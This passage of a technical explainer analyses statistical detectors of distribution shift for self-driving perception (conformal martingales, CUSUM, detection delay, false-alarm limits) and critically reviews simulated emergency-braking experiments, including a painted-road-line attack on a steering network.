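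The designers in the running example asked instead for a long average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) show that the two goals exclude each other, because any detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm. They also warn that a long average doesn't rule out a substantial chance of a very early false alarm.

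The designers can still use Ville's inequality to meet their limit. Suppose the car starts a fresh stake every hour, uses a threshold of 100 and allows only one alarm per hour. Each hour then has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, so false alarms average at most one per 100 hours.

### Frames that resemble their neighbours

The limit on false alarms requires independent p-values, but the p-values of consecutive video frames are not independent. In an extreme case, a car's camera records the same scene for ten seconds, and 200 frames in a row have the same p-value. If the product starts from its initial value, it passes 1,000 whenever that p-value is below about 0.23. Nearly a quarter of ordinary scenes would therefore set off a false alarm, even though the chance of ever having one should be at most 0.1%.

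Cai and Koutsoukos wrote that the stake would keep growing even on ordinary video. In one of their normal simulated episodes, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly, which kept the p-values low until the car had passed it. For the deep SVDD detector, they work around this by multiplying only the p-values in a short sliding window, such as the last ten frames. They argue that frames this close together differ mainly by random noise and are therefore roughly exchangeable.

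That argument is about how the frames in a window relate to each other, but a p-value compares each frame with the calibration set. Ten near-copies of a slightly odd frame may be exchangeable with each other and still all have low p-values. The same objection applies to their VAE detector, which reconstructs one frame several times and treats the p-values as independent. One in a hundred ordinary frames has a p-value near 0.01, and ten reconstructions of such a frame could multiply the stake by nearly ten million.

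Using a window also loses the protection of Ville's inequality. Even with independent p-values, each window has a chance of up to one in a thousand of passing a threshold of 1,000, and there are 72,000 windows an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos chose their thresholds by search instead. The settings they report gave at most two false alarms in 108 ordinary episodes, and several gave none. If the episodes lasted about seven seconds, like the one they describe in detail, they total only 13 minutes of driving. Even with no false alarms in that time, we can rule out only rates above about one every four minutes, with 95% confidence.

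The designers could instead use one frame every ten seconds to make the p-values closer to independent. But five low p-values would then take at least 40 seconds to arrive, and the car would travel 1,080 m in that time.

### Reusing one calibration set

Even unrelated frames have dependent p-values if the detector compares them all with the same calibration set. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, worked out exactly how. If N_j of the first t − 1 ordinary frames had rank j among the calibration scores, the next frame has rank j with probability

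(1 + N_j) / (n + t).

With 99 calibration frames, the first ordinary frame has a 1% chance of outscoring all of them. If the first five ordinary frames all do so, the chance for the sixth rises to 6/105, or 5.7%, because those five make it more likely that the calibration set happened to contain too few high scores. A martingale that is still updated as if the chance were 1% is no longer fair.

*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) found that a martingale that ignores this dependence raises too many false alarms, especially when the calibration set is small.

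The traditional solution is to rank each new frame and then add it to the reference set, which makes the p-values independent and uniform again as long as nothing changes. But after a shift, shifted frames accumulate in the reference set and begin to look normal. Suppose the set contains 1,000 ordinary frames and every shifted frame scores higher than all of them. After 1,000 shifted frames, or 50 seconds, the average p-value has risen from almost 0 to about 0.25.

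Shaer and colleagues keep the calibration set fixed and reduce the winnings instead. Leaving out a scaling constant, their conditional conformal martingale multiplies the stake by

1 + η · (p − 0.5) − |η| · ε, where ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The detector chooses η, the size and direction of the bet, from earlier frames. The penalty ε covers the error from having only n calibration frames. With probability at least 1 − δ, every score's fractional rank in the calibration set is within ε of its true value. For δ = 10%, ε is about 0.12 with 100 calibration frames and 0.04 with 1,000. The stake tends to grow only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than ε.

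They tested the method on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, using a classifier's uncertainty as the score. With at least 500 calibration images, it detected the corruptions sooner than the older version, which has a growing reference set. With 100, it did worse on the subtlest group of corruptions, missing the shift in nine of 150 runs, compared with four for the older version.

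This repair is incomplete, because the false-alarm limit α can fail for a share δ of possible calibration sets. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) puts the overall limit at α + (1 − α)δ, which is 14.5% with the 5% and 10% that Shaer and colleagues used for these values in their simulations. Kuang and Xia also found that the released code fails on tied scores. It raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs when both the calibration data and the stream were fair coin flips. Some monitors, such as those that count how many neurons differ from a stored pattern, produce many ties, so their designers would need to break ties at random.

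Kuang and Xia's own martingale calculates its payouts from the exact probabilities above, so it needs no penalty and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below α. It works with very small calibration sets. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images with 50 calibration images, it needed 20 images to detect 80% of the shifts, while the conditional martingale needed 94. With 20 calibration images, it needed 28, and the conditional martingale did not reach 80% within 5,000.

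Their guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, but a manufacturer uses only one. A simple p-value threshold has the same weakness. With 99 calibration frames and a threshold of 1%, there is a 5% chance that the detector's actual false-alarm rate is about 3% or higher. Kuang and Xia prove that this weakness is partly unavoidable. A method that kept its false-alarm limit for every calibration set and every possible distribution would detect real shifts no more often than it was allowed to raise false alarms. This is because any finite calibration set could have come from a distribution that nearly always produces the supposedly shifted frames.

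None of these repairs deals with the correlation between video frames. All three methods assume that ordinary scores are independent draws from one distribution, and the experiments used artificial numbers and sets of separate photographs.

### Ordinary conditions that always set off the alarm

The p-value's guarantee is also an average over driving conditions. If tunnel frames make up 0.5% of the calibration set and score higher than all other frames, a threshold of 1% per frame flags every tunnel frame, although the overall false-alarm rate is still 1%. The martingale from the running example also raises false alarms in tunnels, because each tunnel frame multiplies its stake by at least 7 and a fresh stake passes 1,000 within four frames. A driver who commutes through a tunnel would get a false alarm every day.

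A common condition can have the same effect. Suppose half the calibration frames were taken by day and half at night, and every night frame scores higher than every day frame. On a night drive, all the p-values fall below 0.5. Even if the frames were otherwise independent, the stake would typically pass 1,000 in a little over two seconds. The training data contain plenty of night driving, but a drive entirely at night is not exchangeable with a mixture of day and night.

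Conformal prediction uses similar ranks to give each image a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability. Sharma and Dutta found that on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, these sets contained the correct label about 86% of the time on average, but almost never for the worst class. The move from photographs to drawings probably caused part of this failure, so averaging does not fully explain it.

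Designers can calibrate each condition separately and compare tunnel frames only with other tunnel frames. To collect 99 tunnel frames, they would need about 20,000 calibration frames in all, which is a practical number. However, this works only if someone anticipated the condition and the car recognises it correctly. When Sharma and Dutta calibrated each class separately, results for the weakest classes improved on ordinary images but not on shifted ones.

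### Valid alarms that miss the shift

A detector can stay within its false-alarm limit and still be useless. If it scored each frame with a random number, its p-values would be uniform both before and after any shift, so it would rarely raise a false alarm but would detect a shift only by luck.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas measure the loss from a poor score with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence per frame that separates the new distribution from the old one. Reducing a frame to a score can lower this divergence but never raise it, and the detector needs more frames when each one provides less evidence. Only the likelihood ratio, or a score equivalent to it, preserves all the evidence, so the choice of score matters as much after calibration as before.

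The bet also has to suit the type of shift. Some feature-based detectors give the single-colour image from a covered lens a lower score than ordinary frames. The image's p-value is then close to 1, and the bet 0.5 · p^(-0.5) halves the stake with every frame. After one second of darkness, the stake has fallen to about a millionth of its former value. A bet that p-values will be unusually high would catch this fault quickly.

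Other shifts push some scores up and others down. Kuang and Xia simulated scores whose standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.5 while the mean stayed the same. Martingales that bet on the average p-value, including the conditional one, almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations. A martingale that bet on p-values near both ends of the range nearly always did. A designer can split the stake equally between the two bets, and the total will then be at least half of what the better bet alone would have reached.

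*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a case in which no choice of bet can detect the shift. If a growing reference set contains no data from before the shift, all the frames come from the same shifted distribution and are exchangeable, so the stake does not grow, however harmful the shift is. Even when some normal data came first, only a small fraction of the martingales detected a shift that reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

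A fixed calibration set also limits detection, because watching the stream for longer provides no more information about what was normal before. Suppose the scores are Gaussian, a shift moves them by half a standard deviation, and the allowed chance of a false alarm is 0.1%. By Kuang and Xia's formula, no method valid for every distribution can detect the shift more than 20% of the time with 20 calibration frames, even in an endless stream. With 100 frames, the limit is 97%.

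Finally, the stake shrinks over long periods of normal driving. A fair bet has an average payout of 1, but rare large wins raise that average, so the typical stake shrinks by about 18% per frame. After one minute of normal driving, it is around 10^-101. Triggering the alarm then takes about 149 frames instead of five, each with a p-value of 0.01, and the car travels 200 m in that time. Detectors that repeatedly restart the bet avoid most of this delay.

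## The trade-off between false alarms and detection delay

The alarm takes 149 frames to respond to a shrunken stake. This is an example of detection delay, the number of observations (or the time) between a change and the alarm. A designer can shorten the delay by lowering the threshold, but this causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, the detector found the change 60 observations later, which was lucky, since the average delay at that threshold is about 250. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112 of the same data.

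### Two ways to limit false alarms

The car in the running example needs an average run length (ARL) of at least 7.2 million frames, or an average of 100 hours before a false alarm. A designer could instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

Setting an average run length (ARL) and limiting the probability of ever having a false alarm have very different results over a car's lifetime. Xie and colleagues note that the time to a false alarm is roughly exponential for common detectors. With an ARL of 100 hours, the chance of a false alarm is therefore about 1% in the first hour, 63% within 100 hours and over 99.9% within 1,000 hours. Limiting the lifetime probability to 1% allows about as much risk over the car's whole life as this ARL allows in the first hour.

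The ARL is also only an average. A detector that raises an alarm on the first frame half the time and otherwise waits 14.4 million frames has an ARL of 7.2 million. Designers can rule out such detectors by also requiring that the chance of a false alarm within m frames is at most m/ARL. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) construct detectors that meet both requirements.

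### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence but never lets the total drop below zero. Let p(x) be the density of an observation before the change and q(x) its density afterwards. The total starts at W₀ = 0, and each new observation xₙ updates it by

Wₙ = max{0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(q(xₙ)/p(xₙ))}.

The alarm sounds when Wₙ reaches a threshold b. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives the rule b = log γ, which guarantees an ARL of at least γ. For the car, b is log(7.2 million), or about 15.8.

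Suppose ordinary scores follow a Gaussian curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a shift raises the mean by δ. Each score x then adds δx − δ²/2 to the total. With δ = 0.5, an ordinary frame lowers the total by an average of 0.125, and a shifted frame raises it by the same average amount.

The total cannot fall below zero, so a long period of normal driving does not build up a deficit that later evidence must offset. The same recursion works for the bet 0.5 · p^(-0.5) if the logarithm of the payout replaces the log-likelihood ratio. Ten frames with p-values of 0.01 are then enough to reach the car's threshold, however long it has been driving.

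*Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) proposes another version for an unknown q. It adds log(α/p-value) to the total for each frame, so p-values below α raise the total and those above α lower it. α must be below 1/e, or about 0.37, for the total to tend downwards in ordinary conditions. With α = 0.05 and a very large calibration set, a threshold of 16.8 gives the required ARL.

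This version of CUSUM would take about seven frames to detect the shift that moved every frame's score into the strangest 1% of ordinary scores. A threshold on single frames took an hour on average.

### The shortest possible delay

The average amount that a shifted frame adds to the CUSUM total is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution and the old one. Since the total has to reach about log(ARL), the delay should be about

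log(ARL) / KL.

Lorden proved in 1971 that no detector can do better than this when the ARL is very large. He measured the average delay for the worst possible moment of change and the worst observations before it. Lai later extended the result to a milder measure, which averages over earlier observations that did not set off an alarm. CUSUM reaches the limit under both measures.

For a Gaussian shift of δ standard deviations in a known direction, the KL divergence is δ²/2 per frame. A shift of half a standard deviation has a KL divergence of 0.125 per frame, so detecting it takes about 126 frames, or 6.3 seconds, in which the car travels 170 m. A shift of two standard deviations has a KL divergence of 2 per frame and takes about 8 frames, or 0.4 seconds, to detect.

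The formula is only approximate for a finite ARL. In the half-standard-deviation case, a threshold of 15.8 gives an ARL roughly 14 times as long as the designers need. They could lower the threshold to about 13.1 and detect the shift in about 100 frames on average. Halme and Koivunen simulated the same shift and found that the delay increased linearly with log(ARL), at the slope the formula predicts.

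Accumulating evidence across frames also makes mediocre scores more useful. With an AUROC of 0.865, only about one OOD frame in 6,000 exceeded the car's single-frame threshold. If the scores are Gaussian and the shift lasts, CUSUM needs about 13 frames to detect it.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. The 4,488 Waymo cars in the earlier example would raise about 450 false alarms a day. Reducing that to one a day would add log(450), or 6.1, to the threshold. The delay would grow by 49 frames for the smaller shift and by three for the larger one.

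Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm delays detection more, because the detector must spread a fixed total risk over an unlimited number of frames. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves that, for a detector that runs for T observations, the delay must grow with log(T) + log(1/p), where p is the allowed probability of a false alarm. With a 1% limit, a good detector would take about 163 frames to find the smaller shift after 100 hours of driving and about 200 after 10,000 hours.

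Saha and Ramdas also point out that the average delay under such a limit is infinite if the detector doesn't know the original distribution. The new distribution could be the original distribution of another stream, and if that stream never changed, the detector would need at least a 99% probability of never raising an alarm. When a few frames from a different distribution come first, some chance of never raising an alarm remains, which makes the average delay infinite. They therefore give a delay that holds with high probability instead of an average.

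### What counts as ordinary

The formula assumes a single ordinary distribution, but a car operates in many ordinary conditions. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the relevant KL divergence is the smallest between the new distribution and any ordinary distribution.

Suppose fog raises the average score two standard deviations above its clear-day level, and darkness raises it 1.5. A detector that must accept only clear days as normal can detect the fog in about 8 frames. If it must also accept night drives, the fog is only half a standard deviation from a normal condition, and the delay grows to 126 frames. A detector that uses a clock to establish that it is daytime avoids the extra delay.

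All these delays also assume that each frame provides independent evidence. If the car meets an independent scene only every ten seconds, 100 hours contain 36,000 scenes instead of 7.2 million frames. The required total falls to log(36,000), or 10.5, but the half-standard-deviation shift now takes 84 scenes, or 14 minutes, to detect. The 6.3-second delay is therefore very optimistic for a score that mostly reflects the scene.

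However, dependence between frames can also help. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that compares how likely each observation is with and without a change, given all the previous observations. If a smear appears on the lens between two otherwise identical frames, the detector could use the earlier frame to predict almost everything in the later one except the smear. It could therefore react quickly, but its designers would need an accurate model of how ordinary video changes from frame to frame.

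### Evidence lost in the score

Reducing a frame to a score can never raise the KL divergence, a result known as the data-processing inequality. A score loses evidence when it gives the same value to inputs with different likelihood ratios.

For example, suppose 90% of ordinary frames show dry road, 5% wet road and 5% snow. After a shift, the shares are 50%, 45% and 5%. Wet frames are now nine times as common, and snowy frames are as common as before. The KL divergence is 0.69, and the delay is about 23 frames.

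A score that only separates dry road from everything else weights wet and snowy frames equally, as if both were five times as common under the new conditions as under the old ones. This understates the evidence from wet frames and overstates it from snowy ones. The new conditions produce nine wet frames for each snowy one, so the understatement has the larger effect. The divergence falls to 0.51 and the delay rises to 31 frames.

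The loss can be much greater when the input has many dimensions. Suppose an embedding has 512 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a shift raises one of them by two standard deviations. If the designers know which number changes, the KL divergence is 2.

Suppose the detector uses only the squared length of the embedding, which here equals the squared Mahalanobis distance. In ordinary conditions the squared length averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The shift raises the average by 4, an eighth of a standard deviation, so the KL divergence is about (1/8)²/2, or 0.008. The delay rises from 8 frames to about 2,000, and the car travels 2.7 km in that time.

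Not knowing which number will change accounts for very little of this increase. The designers could run 1,024 CUSUMs in parallel, one for each direction of change in each of the 512 numbers. To keep the overall ARL, they would have to raise every threshold by log(1,024), or 6.9, according to a formula from Halme and Koivunen. The delay would be about 11 frames. This works because the list of possible changes is short and the designers know the size of the shift. If any combination of the 512 numbers could change, they would need a separate CUSUM for each of the 2^512 combinations.

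A detector can do fairly well without any information about the direction of the shift if it averages the embeddings before computing the length. Random deviations in different frames partly cancel out in the average, while the shift remains. With a window of about 45 frames, the squared length of the average has roughly an even chance of exceeding a suitable threshold. Adding up the lengths for individual frames instead discards the information that the deviations all pointed the same way.

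| What the detector tracks | Delay in frames | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one number that changes | 8 | 0.4 s | 11 m |
| Each of 512 numbers, in both directions | 11 | 0.6 s | 15 m |
| Squared length of the average embedding | 45 | 2.3 s | 61 m |
| Squared length of each embedding | 2,000 | 100 s | 2.7 km |

Designers sometimes reduce an embedding to a smaller number of random combinations of its values. According to *Sketching for Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2015), the delay is then roughly the threshold divided by the remaining KL divergence. Keeping 64 random directions out of 512 preserves an eighth of the divergence on average, so even a detector given the shift in advance would need about 63 frames to detect it instead of 8. *FAST* (2026) proves a similar limit for systems that can observe only part of their data at each step.

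Another approach is to estimate the new distribution from recent frames and use the estimate as q. *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (Malinas, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the number of dimensions grows along with the number of frames in the window, the estimates never become accurate, and their error subtracts from the useful KL divergence. With more dimensions than frames, the usual estimate of the covariance matrix cannot produce a score. For 512 dimensions, the car would have to collect at least 512 frames, which takes nearly 26 seconds. Malinas and colleagues reduce the loss of KL divergence with estimators that correct the covariance matrix for having too little data.

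The best detector also depends on how many dimensions change. Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 simulated data streams, keeping the total KL divergence at 0.5 while 1, 25, 50 or all 100 streams changed. Methods designed for a few affected streams were fastest when few changed, but they lost their advantage as the number grew, and a method that estimates all the shifts together and pulls the estimates towards zero became more competitive. A designer would therefore choose different detectors for a local fault, such as a dead pixel, and a widespread change, such as fog.

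### Martingales that restart

Unlike CUSUM, conformal martingales can be used without knowing p and q, but Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the detection delay of standard versions can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

In one of their examples, the logarithm of the stake falls by an average of 0.041 per observation before the change and can rise by at most 0.459 per observation after it. Making up the loss therefore takes at least 0.041/0.459, or about 9%, of the time over which it built up. After two hours of ordinary driving, the delay would be at least 10.7 minutes.

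Averaging over several bets, as Cai and Koutsoukos do, doesn't solve this. Some bets lose less than others in ordinary conditions, so after a long time nearly all the remaining money is on them, and they may be the wrong bets for the shift that eventually comes. The money is still badly allocated even if the detector measures growth from a more recent starting point. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay can then grow with the square root of the ARL, which is about 2,700 frames for the car, although their result doesn't specify what multiple of it to expect.

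They solve this by starting a new set of bets at every observation, reallocating the money each time, and combining all the stakes. The combined stake controls the ARL if every starting point has a weight of 1, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm if the weights add up to at most 1. The construction builds on *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023), which showed how to add up restarted stakes without losing control of false alarms.

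Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also adjust the score as the data arrive, using the ranks of previous observations. They prove that the resulting detector reaches a delay of log(ARL)/KL, or log(T)/KL under the stricter limit, where T is the number of observations before the change. No detector can improve on these rates, so not knowing either distribution eventually lengthens the delay by only a tiny fraction.

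In one simulation, the mean of Gaussian data rose by 1.2 standard deviations, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 5%. When the change came after 2,000 observations, the restarted detector found it in all 50 runs, with a median delay of 34.5 observations. The ordinary martingale did not find it in any run, even after another 10,000 observations.

The restarted detector needs a long enough period of normal data before the shift. It detected only 28% of shifts that came after 250 observations, but 68% of those that came after 500. With a short history, shifted data soon dominate the detector's growing reference set. The detector would therefore give little protection to a car that starts its drive in unfamiliar conditions.

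The simulations also used a fixed score and a single bet, so they did not test the version for which Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved the optimal rate. The median delay in the simulations was 34.5 observations, more than twice the roughly 15 that the formula gives when it includes the 5% limit. The theory is hard to apply directly to video because it assumes independent observations and one abrupt change that comes late. The computation per frame also grows as the stream gets longer.

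### Sliding windows and gradual shifts

A sliding window also prevents old losses from building up, because the detector discards everything older than the window. The window's length limits which shifts the detector can catch quickly. Shin and colleagues note that the best length depends on the size of the shift, which nobody knows in advance.

In the running example, a window of ten frames suits shifts of about 1.6 standard deviations or more. A shift of half a standard deviation would set off the alarm in only about one window in 5,000, so the car would typically drive for minutes before detecting it. A window of 126 frames suits the small shift but is slow to detect a large one. A detector that averages the scores in this window takes about 29 frames to detect a shift of two standard deviations, compared with 8 for a CUSUM designed for that shift.

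A designer can cover both small and large shifts by running several windows at once. Five windows of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 frames would each get a fifth of the permitted false alarms. This raises the required evidence by log(5), or 1.6, which adds only about 13 frames of delay for the half-standard-deviation shift and one for the larger shift.

Gradual shifts provide little evidence at first. Suppose fog thickens steadily and raises the average score by two standard deviations over five minutes. Even a detector designed for exactly this pattern would need about 950 frames, or 47 seconds, to collect 15.8 units of evidence. A CUSUM designed for a sudden shift of half a standard deviation would take about a minute. Its total tends to stay near zero until the average score has risen by a quarter of a standard deviation.

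Comparing the one-minute delay with the 8-frame delay is misleading, because when the CUSUM raises the alarm, the fog has increased the score by only about 0.4 standard deviations, a fifth of the eventual change. If the driving model still works well in such thin fog, the alarm comes before the model becomes unreliable. For gradual shifts, measuring the delay from when the model becomes unreliable would be more useful, but the detector cannot identify that moment from the scores.

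### Hazards that last a single frame

With some hazards, the detector has to decide from a single frame because there is no time to collect more evidence. A flash of reflected sunlight might make the driving model brake after one bad frame, or an object might come into view so late that the car has to react to the first frame that shows it.

*Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (2014) and *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) examine detectors that have to catch a change with the first observation after it. The second paper proves that, among detectors with the same average run length, the Shewhart test has the highest chance of doing so. This test compares the likelihood ratio of the latest observation with a fixed threshold and ignores earlier ones.

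Even the best possible test can have a very small chance of detecting a shift from a single frame. With the car's limit on false alarms, the threshold for a Gaussian score is about 5.1 standard deviations. If a hazard shifts the score's distribution by two standard deviations, fewer than one in a thousand frames exceed that threshold. Even if the designers accepted a false alarm every minute, the test would catch only about 13% of such frames. For the test to catch 95% at the original limit, the hazard would have to raise the score by 6.8 standard deviations.

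Designers who want to catch both kinds of change can run a Shewhart test and a CUSUM side by side and split the permitted false alarms equally between them. This adds only five or six frames to the CUSUM's delay for the half-standard-deviation shift and hardly changes the single-frame threshold. The Shewhart test will still miss most brief hazards unless they stand out very clearly in a single frame, which requires a better score or a sensor that shows them more distinctly.

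## Detectors that run in real time on sensor streams

The delays calculated so far count frames and leave out the time a computer needs to score each one. After a change on the road, the camera has to capture it, the computer has to score the frame, the decision rule usually has to wait for more frames, and the car has to act. The total response time is the sum of these delays. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) separates computing time from the time spent collecting frames, because computing time depends on the code and the processor, while collection time depends on how fast the sensor delivers data.

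Suppose the car in the running example needs 13 frames of evidence, scores each frame in 37 milliseconds (ms), takes 0.2 seconds to apply the brakes and then slows by 7 m/s each second.

| Part | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing (average wait for the next frame) | 25 ms | 0.7 m |
| Accumulating evidence (12 more frames) | 600 ms | 16 m |
| Computing (scoring the last frame) | 37 ms | 1 m |
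| Responding (applying the brakes and stopping) | 4.1 s | 57 m |

Computing time counts only once here because the car scores each frame while it waits for the next. This works only if scoring takes less than the 50 ms between frames. Otherwise unscored frames pile up, or the detector has to skip some.

### A simulated emergency-braking car

In 2020 Cai and Koutsoukos tested two detectors on an emergency-braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simulated car approaches a stopped car from about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h. Twenty times a second, a neural network estimates the distance between them from a camera image. A second network, trained by trial and error, uses the estimate to brake and should stop the car 1 to 3 m short of the other car.

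CARLA's precipitation setting runs from 0 to 100. The rain changed only the images and did not make the road slippery. The distance network learned from 8,160 images with settings between 0 and 20, and its average error on test images was 0.56 m. Cai and Koutsoukos trained both detectors on the same images and calibrated them on another 2,040 from the same range.

The first detector, a VAE, reconstructs each frame 5, 10 or 20 times, then adds the logarithm of the resulting stake, minus a constant, to a CUSUM total. The second, a deep SVDD network, combines the p-values of the last 5, 10 or 20 frames.

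In each of 200 test episodes, the rain setting started between 0 and 10 and then rose by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame. It stayed within the training range in 108 episodes and passed 20 in the other 92. In one of those 92, the rain setting passed 20 after two seconds, the distance estimate was off by almost 11 m, and the car hit the obstacle.

| Detector | Samples or frames combined | False alarms in 108 episodes | Misses in 92 | Average delay (frames) | Median computing time |
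|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 samples | 0 to 2 | 0 | 17.9 to 19.8 | 18.7 ms |
| VAE | 10 samples | 0 | 0 | 18.7 to 19.3 | 37.4 ms |
| VAE | 20 samples | 0 to 2 | 0 | 17.6 to 18.5 | 75.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 5 frames | 1 to 2 | 0 | 15.1 to 20.9 | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 10 frames | 0 to 1 | 0 | 14.4 to 17.8 | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 20 frames | 0 to 1 | 0 | 12.0 to 13.3 | 2.2 ms |

The ranges cover different thresholds. Delays of 12 to 21 frames are 0.6 to 1.0 seconds, or 16 to 28 m of travel at 27 m/s. Cai and Koutsoukos counted the delays from the moment the rain setting passed 20. If the setting was rising by 0.3 per frame, it had reached only about 25 after 18 frames, so the detectors reacted to rain slightly heavier than any in their training data.

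Cai and Koutsoukos stopped the simulation at each alarm, so the experiment did not include a response to it. A rough calculation suggests that the car could still have stopped. In a normal episode it slowed from 97 km/h to a halt in seven seconds, an average of about 3.8 m/s². If it braked at that rate until an alarm at 2.9 seconds, it would be travelling at 16 m/s with 36 m left, and hard braking would stop it in about 18 m. But a wrong distance estimate might have weakened the braking before the alarm.

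### Weaknesses of the braking test

The autoencoder with 20 samples is too slow for this car. It took 75 ms per frame on a desktop computer with an RTX 2080 graphics card, and a new frame arrived every 50 ms. But Cai and Koutsoukos describe their execution times as much smaller than the frame period. If the detector scored every frame in order, it would fall another 25 ms behind with each one. A shift at frame 40 that takes 18 frames to detect would then set off the alarm about 4.4 seconds into the run instead of 2.9. The delays in the table don't include this lag because they are measured in frames.

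The journal version, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022), reports 65 ms for the same setting, which is still too long. Computing time grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of samples, so the code probably decoded them one at a time. Decoding them as a batch might be fast enough.

The extra samples also seem to help very little. Among the settings without false alarms, going from 5 samples to 20 shortened the delay by 1.4 frames, or 70 ms, but added 56 ms of computing to every frame. This makes sense, because 20 reconstructions of one frame contain no more information about the road than the frame itself does. Additional frames helped the deep SVDD detector much more. Doubling its window from 10 to 20 frames shortened the delay by 4.5 frames and took no more computing time.

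The 2022 paper justifies a window of 10 frames by showing that the average correlation between scores in a window dropped below 0.1 for windows longer than nine frames. But even an average correlation of 0.1 makes the variance of the sum of ten scores 1.9 times what it would be for independent scores, so long runs of low p-values are more common than the martingale's independence assumption implies.

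Cai and Koutsoukos may also have tuned the detectors on the same 200 episodes that they used to report the results. They chose the thresholds with "a simple search" for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, and they mention no separate episodes for this search. The 2022 paper adds that the search also limited false alarms and that collecting OOD episodes can improve the tuning.

The range of good thresholds was narrow. With a 10-frame window, the deep SVDD detector raised one false alarm at a threshold of 12, made no errors at 14, and missed one shift at 15. A designer choosing a threshold before seeing the episodes could easily have picked a worse one. Even with thresholds fixed in advance, 92 detections without a miss would rule out only miss rates above about 3%, and the result would apply only to rain that thickens gradually in one simulator.

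Cai and Koutsoukos later added real recordings from a Ford research car. They trained on a cloudy drive along freeways and bridges and treated a sunny drive through residential streets as OOD. In 50 ordinary and 50 OOD episodes, the original detectors raised no false alarms and missed at most one shift. The average delay was 10 to 14 frames, or 1.4 to 2 seconds at this camera's seven frames a second. Both the weather and the type of road changed, so this was a much larger shift than the rain.

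They also tried giving more weight to the pixels that most affect the driving network's output. This lengthened the delay in the rain test by about one frame for deep SVDD and by three to five for the autoencoder. They consider the later alarms more appropriate, because the distance estimate was still accurate when the rain had just passed 20.

The nearest-neighbour score, which they had already ruled out for real vehicles, took about two seconds per frame on raw pixels. Faster code would probably reduce this. Comparing a frame with 8,160 images of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 billion multiplications, which a good graphics card can do in a small fraction of a second.

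### Painted lines and stored examples

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested the detectors on an attack in which black lines painted on the road can mislead a network that computes steering directly from camera images, making the car follow a path the attacker chose. They trained and calibrated the detectors on 633 images of unpainted roads, then ran 105 episodes with painted lines. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, and the car crashed in 69 of them.

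All 105 alarms were correct as OOD alarms, because painted lines were absent from training, but 36 of them were not followed by a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open how to tell, from the images alone, which alarms will precede a crash. They also give no false-alarm count for unpainted roads in this test, which matters because a detector that always sounded the alarm would also have scored 105 out of 105.

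Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used the same attack episodes to measure how early an alarm comes. Their detector warned of all 69 crashes, on average 5 to 16 frames (0.5 to 1.6 seconds) ahead. Depending on the setting, 7% to 12% of its crash predictions were false. They chose the reported settings based on results from these episodes, so the detector may separate crashes from harmless episodes less well on new ones.

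The detector stores a small set of training images, chosen so that every other training image closely resembles one of them. It compares each new frame with the stored images by brightness, contrast and local pattern, and raises an alarm when enough recent frames resemble none of them. In the braking scenario, it stored 145 of the 4,488 training images, or 36 with a looser definition of resemblance. Scoring a frame on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card took about 20 ms with 145 images and 6 ms with 36.

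Yang and colleagues put a cyclist in front of a braking system that had trained only on cars, and the system crashed in all 27 episodes. The detector raised an alarm in every episode when it had 145 stored images, but missed two when it had only 36, though it ran faster with the smaller set.

Yang and colleagues report an average delay close to zero for heavy rain, compared with Cai and Koutsoukos's 12 to 21 frames. The two numbers aren't comparable, because Yang and colleagues trained on rain settings from 0 to 10 but started counting the delay at 20, when the detector had already seen unfamiliar rain for some time. Otherwise, a rule that requires five unusual frames could not respond with no delay.

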